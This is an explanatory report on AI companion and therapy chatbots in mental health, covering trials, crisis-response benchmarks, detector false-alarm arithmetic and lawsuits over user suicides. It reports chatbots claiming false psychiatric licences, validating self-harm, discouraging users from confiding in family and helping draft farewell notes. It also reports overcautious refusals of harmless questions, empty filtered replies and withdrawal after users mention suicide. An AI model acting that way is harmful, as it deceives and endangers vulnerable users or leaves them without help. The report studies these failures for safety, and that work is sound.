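Suhas and colleagues blame safety training, but all four models they tested had been through it, so they had no model without it for comparison. The scores also came from three AI judges whose ratings of appropriateness differed widely, with one averaging 0.52 and another 0.90. Telling someone that the danger has passed may well be right when they relive an assault alone at home rather than in a therapist's office. The test is better evidence that these models could not deliver a particular treatment than that their replies harm ordinary users.

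Telling a model to act as a therapist doesn't reliably make it safer. In tests with simulated patients, *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) found that plain ChatGPT was often safer than models instructed to use motivational interviewing, a structured style of counselling. Moore and colleagues had found that instructions helped, so the effect probably depends on the instructions and the model.

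The length of the conversation also matters. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, 2026) tested three models in long supportive conversations and recorded when they first overstepped a safety boundary. This took an average of 9.21 turns with a fixed series of messages and 4.64 when the simulated user adapted to the replies.

Developers can train models to do better at clinical work. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), a model trained on simulated first interviews with psychiatric patients missed fewer warning signs than the original model and was less likely to underrate how urgent a case was. It also interviewed better when psychiatrists played the patients and graded the transcripts. It still failed in some cases where the patient hid an acute risk behind ordinary complaints.

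### Chatbots that claim to be licensed

Three of the ten bots in Clark's study, two Character.AI characters and Nomi, presented themselves as licensed therapists. Moore and colleagues report that another Character.AI bot, named "Licensed CBT Therapist", had nearly 20 million chats.

In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over a chatbot character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. Emilie brought up depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether she could judge if medication might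 help, Emilie replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". The character also claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London and to hold a Pennsylvania licence, and gave a licence number that the state says is invalid. By 17 April 2026, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

A chatbot can claim to be a licensed psychiatrist even if no one at the company wrote that claim. If the text given to the model describes a psychiatrist whose patient asks about her licence, the model will likely continue it by saying she has one. It can generate a licence number in a plausible format in the same way.

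The state relies on its Medical Practice Act, which forbids practising medicine, or offering to, without a licence. The act does not require the state to show that anyone was harmed. The state's Shapiro Administration also announced that it would seek a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply before the case is decided. Character.AI has said that every chat carries a disclaimer telling users to treat what characters say as fiction and not to rely on them for professional advice. The law firm Duane Morris pointed out in *No AI Law, No Problem*, a commentary published that month, that a user had created the character and that no court had ruled on the allegations.

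Four days after the lawsuit, Smith (2026), the editor of a local news site, tried another Character.AI bot, which described itself as a "trained, licensed mental health professional". Seven US states now ban AI therapy chatbots, according to Ruder (2026).

A companion that doesn't claim to provide therapy can still leave users thinking they are getting it. Diel and colleagues call this a "therapeutic misconception", in which a chatbot's simulated empathy leads people to overestimate the help it can give and overlook its limits. Marketing words such as "compassionate" may add to the effect. Only two of the 32 conceptual papers in their review raise the idea, and both offer arguments rather than data, so they don't show how common the misconception is.

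A person can know that she is talking to a machine and still believe that it is treating her depression, so reminders that it is a machine may not correct that belief. In *Debate*, a position paper on young people's mental health, Schleider and Morris (2026) see no clear evidence that such reminders make conversations safer.

### What trials of therapy chatbots have found

Some chatbots do reduce symptoms. The largest recent synthesis is by Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, who combined 29 randomised trials in adults with at least mild depression or anxiety. They report results as an effect size, g:

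g = (average change with the chatbot − average change in the control group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary, so g puts trials that used different questionnaires on one scale. A negative g means symptoms fell further with the chatbot.

| Outcome in the analysis by Gong and colleagues | At the end of treatment | At the longest follow-up |
|---|---|---|
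| Depression | −0.55 | −0.32 |
| Anxiety | −0.26 | −0.19 (not statistically significant) |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.55 means the average person with a chatbot ended up better off than about 71% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. At follow-up, the first figure was about 63%. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low or very low because many trials had a high risk of bias and their results varied a lot. They estimate that the true effect on depression in a new setting could range from −1.23, a very large benefit, to 0.13, a slight disadvantage.

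Other reviews find smaller or less certain effects. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, published in November 2026, reports an effect of −0.40 on depression across ten trials and almost none on anxiety. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* reports −0.46 for depression, but the margin of error includes zero. Suhas and colleagues cite a review of 18 trials in which the benefits peaked at about eight weeks and had mostly disappeared three months after treatment. The benefit for depression shrinks over time, and the reviews disagree about whether any of it lasts.

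Much of this evidence comes from older chatbots that follow a script. In the first trial of a mental health chatbot, students used Woebot for two weeks. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports an effect size of about 0.44 for depression in Woebot's favour and no difference in anxiety. In late 2025, *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* analysed the scripted and language-model chatbots separately. It found a modest benefit for depression symptoms from scripted chatbots and too few trials to judge those based on language models.

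In 2025, Heinz and colleagues published the best-known trial of a language model, Therabot. Of the 210 participants, some used Therabot for four weeks while others stayed on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression and anxiety fell significantly, and *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a later study of a chatbot used alongside group therapy, describes the effects as large. Moore and colleagues report that, as safeguards, the trial's researchers excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, used a second model to detect crises, and had clinicians review every message Therabot sent.

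### Why the results do not carry over to companions

An ordinary AI companion has no clinician reading its messages and is open to people the Therabot trial excluded. Diel and colleagues see a general mismatch between trials, which mostly study purpose-built tools under supervision, and reports of severe harm, which mostly come from people using general chatbots on their own.

Companion use can also last longer than treatment does in trials. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of reviews, includes one review of 32 trials, about 25 of which lasted eight weeks or less. Some people talk to the same companion for years. A course of therapy is meant to end, but a companion company earns more if the user stays.

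*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a small trial that assigned 147 adults to a purpose-built therapy app, ordinary ChatGPT or no chatbot for three weeks. On a standard depression questionnaire, both chatbot groups improved more than the group without one, by 0.47 standard deviations with the app and 0.44 with ChatGPT. Neither chatbot showed a significant benefit on a second depression scale or on measures of anxiety and well-being. If ChatGPT can do as well as a therapy app, the app's specialised design may matter less than its makers suppose.

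Kuta and colleagues asked the ChatGPT group to have three conversations a week, each at least ten minutes long, about whatever was bothering them, so participants were not using it as a companion. The trial excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. Participants knew which group they were in, so some of the improvement may reflect their expectations. The much larger British trial by Kirk and colleagues came closer to companion use and found no discernible benefit to psychological health after four weeks.

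Procedures for detecting acute risks such as self-harm are rare even in research. Suhas and colleagues cite a review that found them in only 18% of studies of tools for clients.

### The case for a bridge to care

Without a chatbot, many people would get no help. Schleider and Morris note that more than half of young Americans with mental health needs get no support, and that many cannot arrange therapy without their parents. They think a chatbot should recognise when a user is distressed and offer a short, tested exercise outside the conversation, along with a route to human care. In their view, it should not refuse to talk about distress or attempt open-ended therapy.

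Single-session interventions are exercises that can take as little as ten minutes. In one randomised study on a social media platform, people who received such an exercise were more than twice as likely to use the crisis resources offered as people who saw only a standard crisis-line message. In a large trial of adolescents with raised depressive symptoms, two online exercises led to lower symptoms three months later than a supportive comparison did. But when researchers tested 12 exercises on American adults, only two reduced depression throughout the four-week follow-up.

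These studies support the exercises themselves more than the idea that a companion can lead people to them. None of the studies that Schleider and Morris describe tested whether someone would leave an intimate conversation with a companion to do an exercise. Schleider and Morris also have a stake in the idea, since they worked on some of the studies they cite and Morris runs Koko, a company that OpenAI and Character.AI pay to help support their users' mental health. Still, a fixed exercise has a clear advantage over improvised therapy because researchers can test it before anyone in distress sees it.

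## How companions respond to users in suicidal crisis

Anyone thinking about suicide can reach a person now by calling or texting 988 in the United States, or by calling Samaritans on 116 123 in Britain and Ireland, Lifeline on 13 11 14 in Australia, Lifeline on 0800 543 354 in New Zealand, or local emergency services elsewhere.

A crisis protocol is the series of steps a system follows when a user seems to be in danger. It has to detect the risk, choose a reply, refer the user to help and follow up. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, describe the similar steps clinicians usually take with young people: find out how severe and how immediate the danger is, connect those at high risk with emergency services, and encourage them to tell a parent or another trusted adult. Some clinicians also write a safety plan with the patient, listing warning signs,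 ways to cope and people to contact. Text lines staffed by people reduce distress in the short term, but researchers do not yet know whether even these reduce suicidal thoughts or attempts.

A chatbot's language model handles much of the response to a suicidal crisis as it writes its reply. Some companies add a classifier, a separate program that scores messages for signs of danger. If the score is high enough, the app can show a helpline number or pass the conversation to a more cautious model.

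### Hints and fiction

Chatbots detect suicide risk best when a user states the danger outright. Zuromski and colleagues report that chatbots do well with messages that are plainly low-risk or plainly high-risk, and worse with those in between. In one study they cite, chatbots responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time to researcher-written prompts that only implied suicidal thinking. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that every model they tested handled indirect or ambiguous signals poorly.

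Teenagers in particular tend to hint at suicidal thoughts or reveal them a little at a time. A boy might mention on Monday that he has given away his games console, on Wednesday that he can't sleep and on Friday that next term won't matter. A classifier that scores one message at a time might flag none of them. Common Sense Media (2025), an American advocacy group, found that every platform it tested missed some hints of this sort, which it called "missed breadcrumbs".

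Suicidal users are also hard to recognise on role-play apps, because a user may be writing as a character who wants to die, and the words alone don't show whether the user feels the same way. An app has to allow dark scenes to be useful for fiction, but if it treats them all as fiction, it will miss people who can only say such things through a character. General assistants have the same problem. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, reported that recent models would still help with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that the story was about the user.

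Chatbots also make the opposite mistake. Zuromski and colleagues cite a study in which many refused even harmless questions, such as what suicide is.

### Why most alarms can be false

A company can make its suicide-risk detector more sensitive, but this also causes more false alarms. Because few users are suicidal in any given week, false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones.

If 0.15% of 200,000 users are at risk, that is 300 people. The detector has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90% of them. Its specificity is 99%, so it wrongly flags 1% of the other users.

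| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 270 | 1,997 | 2,267 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 197,703 | 197,733 |

Only 270 of the 2,267 flagged users, or about 12%, are at risk. The general formula, with p for the share of users at risk, is:

share of flagged users at risk = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

Catching all 300 people at risk would raise the share of flagged people who are actually at risk from 12% to only 13%. Raising specificity to 99.9% would bring that share to 57%, because nearly all the errors are false alarms from the much larger group who are not at risk.

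The harm from a false alarm depends on what the app does next. If it asks a flagged user how she is feeling, a mistake does little harm. If it alerts her parents or the police, almost nine in ten alerts would be wrong, and some of the users wrongly reported would probably stop confiding in anyone.

### How many users are in crisis

The 0.15% in the example comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing each kind of sensitive conversation, reviewed its definitions with outside experts, and estimated how often such conversations occurred in real use.

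| Sign in OpenAI's estimates | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These shares are small, but ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users. In *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, The Decoder calculates that 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal intent each week and 560,000 show signs of psychosis or mania. Some people fall into more than one group.

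Estimates like these are very sensitive to detection errors. The detector in the example would flag 1.13% of users, more than seven times the true share, so anyone using it to count people at risk would have to correct for its errors. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change the results significantly, but its announcement gives no error rates.

The figure for users also leaves out people who only hint at suicidal thoughts. Because it covers a single week, it can't show whether the same people return each week or different people do, which would make the yearly total much larger. It also doesn't measure ChatGPT's effect on them, since people who already have suicidal thoughts use chatbots too, and some may feel better after talking to one.

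OpenAI reported that clinicians who compared replies in hard conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesired answers from its new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. But the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time across the kinds of conversation they rated, so even experts often disagree about what a good reply is.

### Companion apps compared with general chatbots

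*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 companions and 10 general assistants on three simulated teenage emergencies: suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. One researcher played the teenager, using prompts based on cases from medical training. Two paediatricians rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

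| Rating in the study by Brewster and colleagues | General assistants (30 conversations) | Companions (45 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 83.3% | 22.2% |
| Empathetic | 93.3% | 42.2% |
| Easy to understand | 96.7% | 71.1% |
| Recognised the need for more urgent or professional care | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 73.3% | 11.1% |

The companions did worse than the general assistants even on empathy, which is much of what their makers sell. Fewer than half of the companions had a written policy on self-harm content, whereas all ten general assistants did. The study tested each chatbot only once per emergency, and 25 of the 75 conversations were about suicide, though ratings were similar across the three topics. In *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, Brewster told Science News that it was hard to make a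 general statement about quality because the team had not compared the chatbots with clinicians.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with newer systems in mid-2026. A language model played six invented people in Singapore, from teenagers to an elderly person, in 960 conversations of 20 turns. The user had suicidal thoughts in half of the conversations and a suicide plan in the other half. A second model checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours, including discouraging human contact, validating harmful beliefs and giving dangerous instructions.

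| System tested by Liao and colleagues | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Replika and three Character.AI characters | 58–95% |
| Grok 4.3 | 65–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28–43% |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | 10–23% |

The companions averaged 15.1 instances of unsafe behaviour per conversation, and the general chatbots averaged 5.0. Among the general chatbots, Grok averaged 12.0 and the others about 2.7. A general chatbot can therefore be about as unsafe as a companion, which supports JCOTS's view that policy should not depend on how a company markets its product. When the user had a plan, the companions were more likely to glorify or normalise suicide, encourage harmful steps or give dangerous information.

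These counts give mild and serious lapses equal weight. The judge was GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that may have favoured OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, and two disagreed with the definition of "substituting professional care". But the gap between the best and worst systems is probably too wide for these problems to explain.

### A persona built to please

Companions probably do badly partly because a good reply to someone in danger can be out of character. A companion playing an adoring girlfriend is more likely to express affection and loyalty than to disagree with the user or advise them to call someone else.

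*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested Replika's girlfriend and boyfriend modes with nine simulated users who had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, or belonged to the misogynistic "incel" subculture. Each first chatted with Replika about everyday life to build a history, then raised riskier subjects. Of 1,674 replies, an automated classifier labelled 39.8% as mainly expressing curiosity and 20.7% as caring. Disapproval was almost absent. Replika often mirrored or normalised what the user said, including talk of self-harm, and 15.2% of its replies were harmful.

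That percentage covers many subjects besides suicide, and Juneja and Lomidze chose scenarios likely to cause trouble. Still, their results show how a reply can sound kind but be unsafe, because a caring question may keep a user talking about self-harm without reducing the danger.

General models have some of the same bias. Zuromski and colleagues cite research in which chatbots rated possible replies to people with suicidal thoughts. The chatbots consistently rated warm or validating replies higher than suicide experts did, even when the experts judged those replies clinically inappropriate.

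### What newer models still leave out

Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. The newest general models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they directed users to human support much more often than older models such as GPT-4o.

The remaining failures tend to occur when the user asks for help with a task, such as writing a farewell note. Axios' *Study* (2026), a news report on the findings, describes replies that urge the user to seek support and then supply what the user asked for. This is an improvement on older models, which more often supplied it without expressing concern. But a test that only looks for a helpline number would pass such a reply even though it also helps with the task.

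Newer models are also better at sounding supportive than at finding out how serious the danger is. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models, in 125 configurations, on 200 simulated cases, most of which involved suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. The average score was 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement and 79.9 for exploring risk, which includes asking about the user's circumstances and what might protect them. Scores for exploring risk ranged from 22.1 to 93.1.

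*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout et al., 2026) found a similar gap between recognising a crisis and acting on it. Clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm and revised a checklist for each. Three AI judges applied the checklists to replies from 25 models. The median model met 94.5% of the requirements for avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation. Even when models fully recognised the crisis, 35.3% of the time they missed at least one of the steps clinicians recommended for getting help.

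Still, in a sample of 200 such conversations, 94.5% included some route to human help, though it was often generic or incomplete. Rein and colleagues also found that longer replies scored higher. The top model, Muse Spark 1.2, typically wrote 747 words, which may be more than someone in acute distress would read. It fell to seventh place after scores were adjusted for length.

It is also unclear whether the models miss checklist requirements because they lack the ability to meet them or because they follow a different standard. Rein and colleagues showed each model its own reply beside a clinician's reply that met a requirement the model had missed. The models picked the clinician's reply as the better message only about 10% of the time. When told what the requirement was, they could usually identify which reply met it. A developer could therefore train models to follow the clinicians' standard,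 but the test can't prove that this standard leads to fewer deaths.

Safety filters can also fail by leaving users without a reply. Rein and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 returned an empty reply in up to 7.5% of attempts. The rate was 34.2% in conversations about escalating distress but only 0.8% in those about planning suicide, so the filter seems to have reacted more to agitation than to danger. The researchers used the model through a developer service and could not tell where the filter was applied, so people using the ordinary app may never have encountered it. The next version, Fable 5.1, returned empty replies in 1.7% of attempts.

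### Very long conversations

Most crisis tests are short by the standards of companion use. Nearly all of the longer conversations in *DistressBench* have three user messages, while the other two benchmarks stop at 20 turns. None of these tests reproduces the history of someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year.

Safety may decline as a chat goes on because a model that has repeatedly agreed with the user is more likely to agree again. The app may also have to drop old messages, including the one in which the user first mentioned suicide, to make room for new ones. Zuromski and colleagues cite a study in which unsafe content increased as conversations went on, and in Cheng's tests of supportive chats, models also eventually overstepped safety boundaries.

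Other evidence is harder to interpret. Models in *DistressBench* scored 68.5% on conversations with several turns and 74.2% on single exchanges, but the longer cases may have been harder. Separately, testers spent about 40 exchanges trying to draw harmful behaviour from one small model and succeeded in 18 of 20 sessions. Deliberate attacks on a single model are weak evidence of how often ordinary chats go wrong. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations, though it designed and ran that test itself.

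### After the helpline number

Many chatbots' crisis protocols end with a referral. Users still have to make the call, and outsiders can't see how many do because the companies hold the data. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. None reported using a crisis line a chatbot had suggested, and some found the suggestion distressing.

Schleider and Morris argue that refusals and generic referrals may protect companies from liability without helping the user. Some users have said that refusals feel dismissive, which may discourage them from seeking help again. A teenager who turned to a chatbot because she was afraid of going to hospital or of her parents finding out may already have decided against calling a helpline.

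Models can also withdraw in less obvious ways, such as no longer inviting the user to keep talking. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd et al., 2025) warns that users may feel abandoned when a chatbot pulls back after they mention suicide. The study found that one open model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further conversation as the signs of risk increased. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a guide for companies and researchers, cites a test of six well-known models, few of which consistently kept the conversation open.

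There is little evidence that referrals themselves do harm. Interviews can show that some people feel rejected, but not how many, or whether they end up at greater risk than people who received no referral. Zuromski and colleagues still regard a referral as the bare minimum. The criticism applies best to replies that give only a phone number. A chatbot could also ask what makes calling difficult and stay in the conversation. Outside chatbots, gently questioning people's reluctance to seek help has increased their use of it. In a trial cited by Schleider and Morris, hopelessness also fell more among users who saw an enhanced crisis message than among those who saw only the standard one.

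Staying in the conversation also carries a risk, because a user who feels the chat is enough may put off telling anyone else while her condition gets worse.

A "warm handoff" would connect her directly to a human counsellor instead of leaving her to make contact. Some platforms already let users contact a helpline from the chat window. But an automatic handoff would produce more false alarms than any helpline could answer. Among 800 million weekly users, the detector in the earlier example would flag about nine million people a week, nearly eight million of whom would not be at risk. Letting users choose whether to accept the handoff would reduce the number of calls, but a company would still need a plan for when no counsellor is free. Someone would also have to check on the user the next day, which a companion can imitate with a message but cannot do in person.

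*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026) reports that 3% of surveyed student users of the companion app Replika said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Zuromski and colleagues describe the same group as saying that it had prevented a suicide attempt, which is a stronger claim. The survey had no comparison group to show what would have happened without Replika. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young chatbot users over time to see whether their risk of suicide changed.

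## Deaths linked to chatbots and what the lawsuits have established

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found that a chatbot caused a user's suicide, although several families believe this happened and many of them have sued. Their cases provide rare evidence of what chatbots write over weeks or months to real people in danger, though much of it comes from legal complaints.

### The Belgian man who used Chai

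The first widely reported case became public in March 2023. A Belgian man in his thirties, who had become extremely anxious about climate change, spent six weeks talking to Eliza, a character on the companion app Chai, and then died by suicide. His widow showed the chat logs to journalists, who reported that Eliza had gone along with his idea that giving up his life could help save the planet. She believes he would still be alive without those conversations, but the logs can't show whether she is right, because he was already anxious before he began talking to Eliza.

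Chai's founder acknowledged the death, and the app began adding helpful text beneath messages on risky subjects. A journalist who tested the changes still got very harmful replies about suicide. Chai Research was tuning its app for longer conversations around this time, but nobody has shown that this affected what Eliza wrote to the man.

### Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025) contains the fullest official account of Sewell Setzer III's death. It is an early ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in a lawsuit by his mother, Megan Garcia. At that stage, a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the account is Garcia's version and not a finding by the court.

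Sewell started using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Within a couple of months he had become withdrawn, and he left his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about Character.AI diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, and blamed social media. On 23 February 2024, Sewell's parents took away his phone. He found it five days later, exchanged messages with the character he felt he had fallen in love with, and died soon afterwards.

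The messages are the firmest evidence. In one exchange, the character asked the teenager to promise to ignore the romantic interest of other women. The claims that the app addicted him and caused his death are allegations. Character Technologies said it cared deeply about its users' safety, as FOX 10 Phoenix reported in *Judge rejects AI chatbots' free speech defense following teen's death*. In court the company relied mainly on legal defences, and no trial tested the facts.

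Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died in November 2023, three months before Sewell. Her parents sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in September 2025, according to NTD's *Colorado Parents Sue Google and AI Product After Teen Daughter's Suicide* (2025). Juliana had reportedly told a character based on a video game hero about her suicidal thoughts. Other characters had sexually explicit conversations with her and often started them.

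### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025. His parents found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and sued OpenAI that August. He had begun using ChatGPT for help with schoolwork in September 2024 and, according to the lawsuit, started telling it about suicidal thoughts in November.

His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him draft a farewell note. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages but no one intervened, and that the company removed safeguards and rushed the release of GPT-4o, the model he used.

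OpenAI called Adam's death devastating but denied responsibility. It said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people. It also said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, looked for information elsewhere, including on another AI platform, and got past warnings by saying he was creating a character. It argued that he had broken its terms of use. Separately, OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

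Much of what both sides say could be true. A chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and, on other nights, discourage a boy from talking to his mother. A jury would have to decide how much each kind of message mattered.

### The suits of 2026

In February 2026, the California Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) coordinated Raine's case with similar lawsuits. The lawyers' request for the order, quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), describes eight of the twelve cases. Five of those eight involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Coordination makes the cases easier to manage but doesn't decide whether any of the claims are valid.

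More lawsuits followed. In June a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). Other cases concern delusions or killings, including one over a Florida man's use of Gemini (Bloomberg Law, *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, 2026).

On 14 October the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who had died in April, sued OpenAI. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, says he was healthy, did well at school and had no history of mental health problems. It alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into bleak philosophical conversations that convinced him over three months that he could not have a good life. It also says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If that is accurate, it rules out some other explanations for his death but doesn't show that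 ChatGPT caused it.

The November case concerns a girl who survived. Her parents sued Google over conversations that the 13-year-old, called Emma in the lawsuit, had on a laptop issued by her school in North Carolina. The school had blocked ChatGPT and the Gemini app, but she could still use Google's search engine, which includes a chatbot called AI Mode. On 17 March 2026, monitoring software flagged a document titled "Funeral", according to *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The New Indian Express. Her mother logged into her account and saw her writing a farewell letter, and her father intervened.

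*Emma v. Google* (2026), by the family's lawyers at the EdTech Law Center, says the warning came from a counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier but still received its alerts. The parents allege that the chatbot told Emma she had several severe disorders, helped her plan a funeral and coached her to hide her distress. By March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it, and at one point she asked how to stop. Google told AFP that it was reviewing the claims and that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and protections against attempts to bypass those safeguards.

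Emma's parents also rely on California's companion chatbot law, although she was using a search engine. If the case gets that far, a court may have to decide whether the law covers a general-purpose product when a child uses it as a companion.

### What the families have to prove

Most of these lawsuits use product liability law, which also covers faulty brakes and unsafe toys. The main claims differ in what a family must show about the company or its product.

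| Claim | What the family must show | Example of an allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The design was unreasonably dangerous, even if the company was careful | Character.AI's characters seemed too human (Setzer) |
| Failure to warn | The company didn't warn of a danger it knew about or should have known about | The parents didn't know a school laptop gave access to Gemini (Emma) |
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care | OpenAI rushed safety testing (Raine) |

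States use different tests for a defective design. Under one test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Adam Raine's parents argue that ChatGPT failed this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal. The test is hard to apply to such a new product because customers may have no settled idea of how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal teenager.

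Under all three claims, the family must also prove that the company's fault or the product's defect caused the harm. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which can break the legal link between a company's conduct and a death. There are exceptions, and the outcome can depend heavily on whether the company could have foreseen the danger. In a lawsuit over a mass shooting, OpenAI has similarly argued that it could not have known what the attacker planned, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence may be harder to use in Raine's case if OpenAI's system did flag his messages.

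### Free speech and the definition of a product

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because users have a right to receive its chatbots' output. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech at that stage. She found that the company had compared chatbots with video games and social media without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM are speech".

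She left the free-speech question open, although some headlines announced that she had rejected the defence. A fuller argument could still succeed in another court. FIRE, a free-speech group, offered one in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), which argues that developers make expressive choices when they train a model, so its output carries their expression. That argument seems stronger for a deliberately written persona than for a reply nobody at the company foresaw. The same defence is in dispute in the shooting case, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

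The company also argued that its chatbot was not a product because it was software, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Conway ruled that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

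The line between an app and the expression within it is easy to draw for a missing age check, which is plainly part of the app. It is much harder to draw for a character that tells a boy she loves him, because the words are expression but the company may have designed the system to produce them. Future cases may depend on where courts draw this line, since what a chatbot writes can be its most dangerous feature.

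Conway also let most of the other claims proceed. She dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She kept Google in the case because Garcia had alleged that it supplied technology for Character.AI and knew of the dangers. These rulings meant only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

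### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, often protects online companies from liability for content that other people post, such as a harmful video. It is a weaker defence for a chatbot's replies because the company's own system generates them, though a company could argue that its users supplied a character's description or steered the conversation.

No court appears to have ruled on whether Section 230 applies in a case about a chatbot and a suicide. Conway's order doesn't list it among the main defences that Character Technologies and Google raised. The nearest guidance comes from social media cases. In February 2026, a California judge tentatively decided that Section 230 did not protect TikTok from claims that its features are addictive and harmful to children, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost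 From Judge* (2026). Lawyers suing chatbot companies could make a similar argument about streaks and notifications, but it wouldn't settle who is responsible for the chatbot's words.

### The settlements and the states' lawsuits

In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's case and others brought by parents in Colorado, New York and Texas, as JURIST reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies did not disclose the terms. Character.AI had barred minors from open-ended chats in November 2025.

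Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost and publicity of a trial, so a settlement is not evidence that the allegations were true. The settlement also meant that no appeal court would review Conway's decision. Other judges can use the reasoning in her order, but they don't have to follow it.

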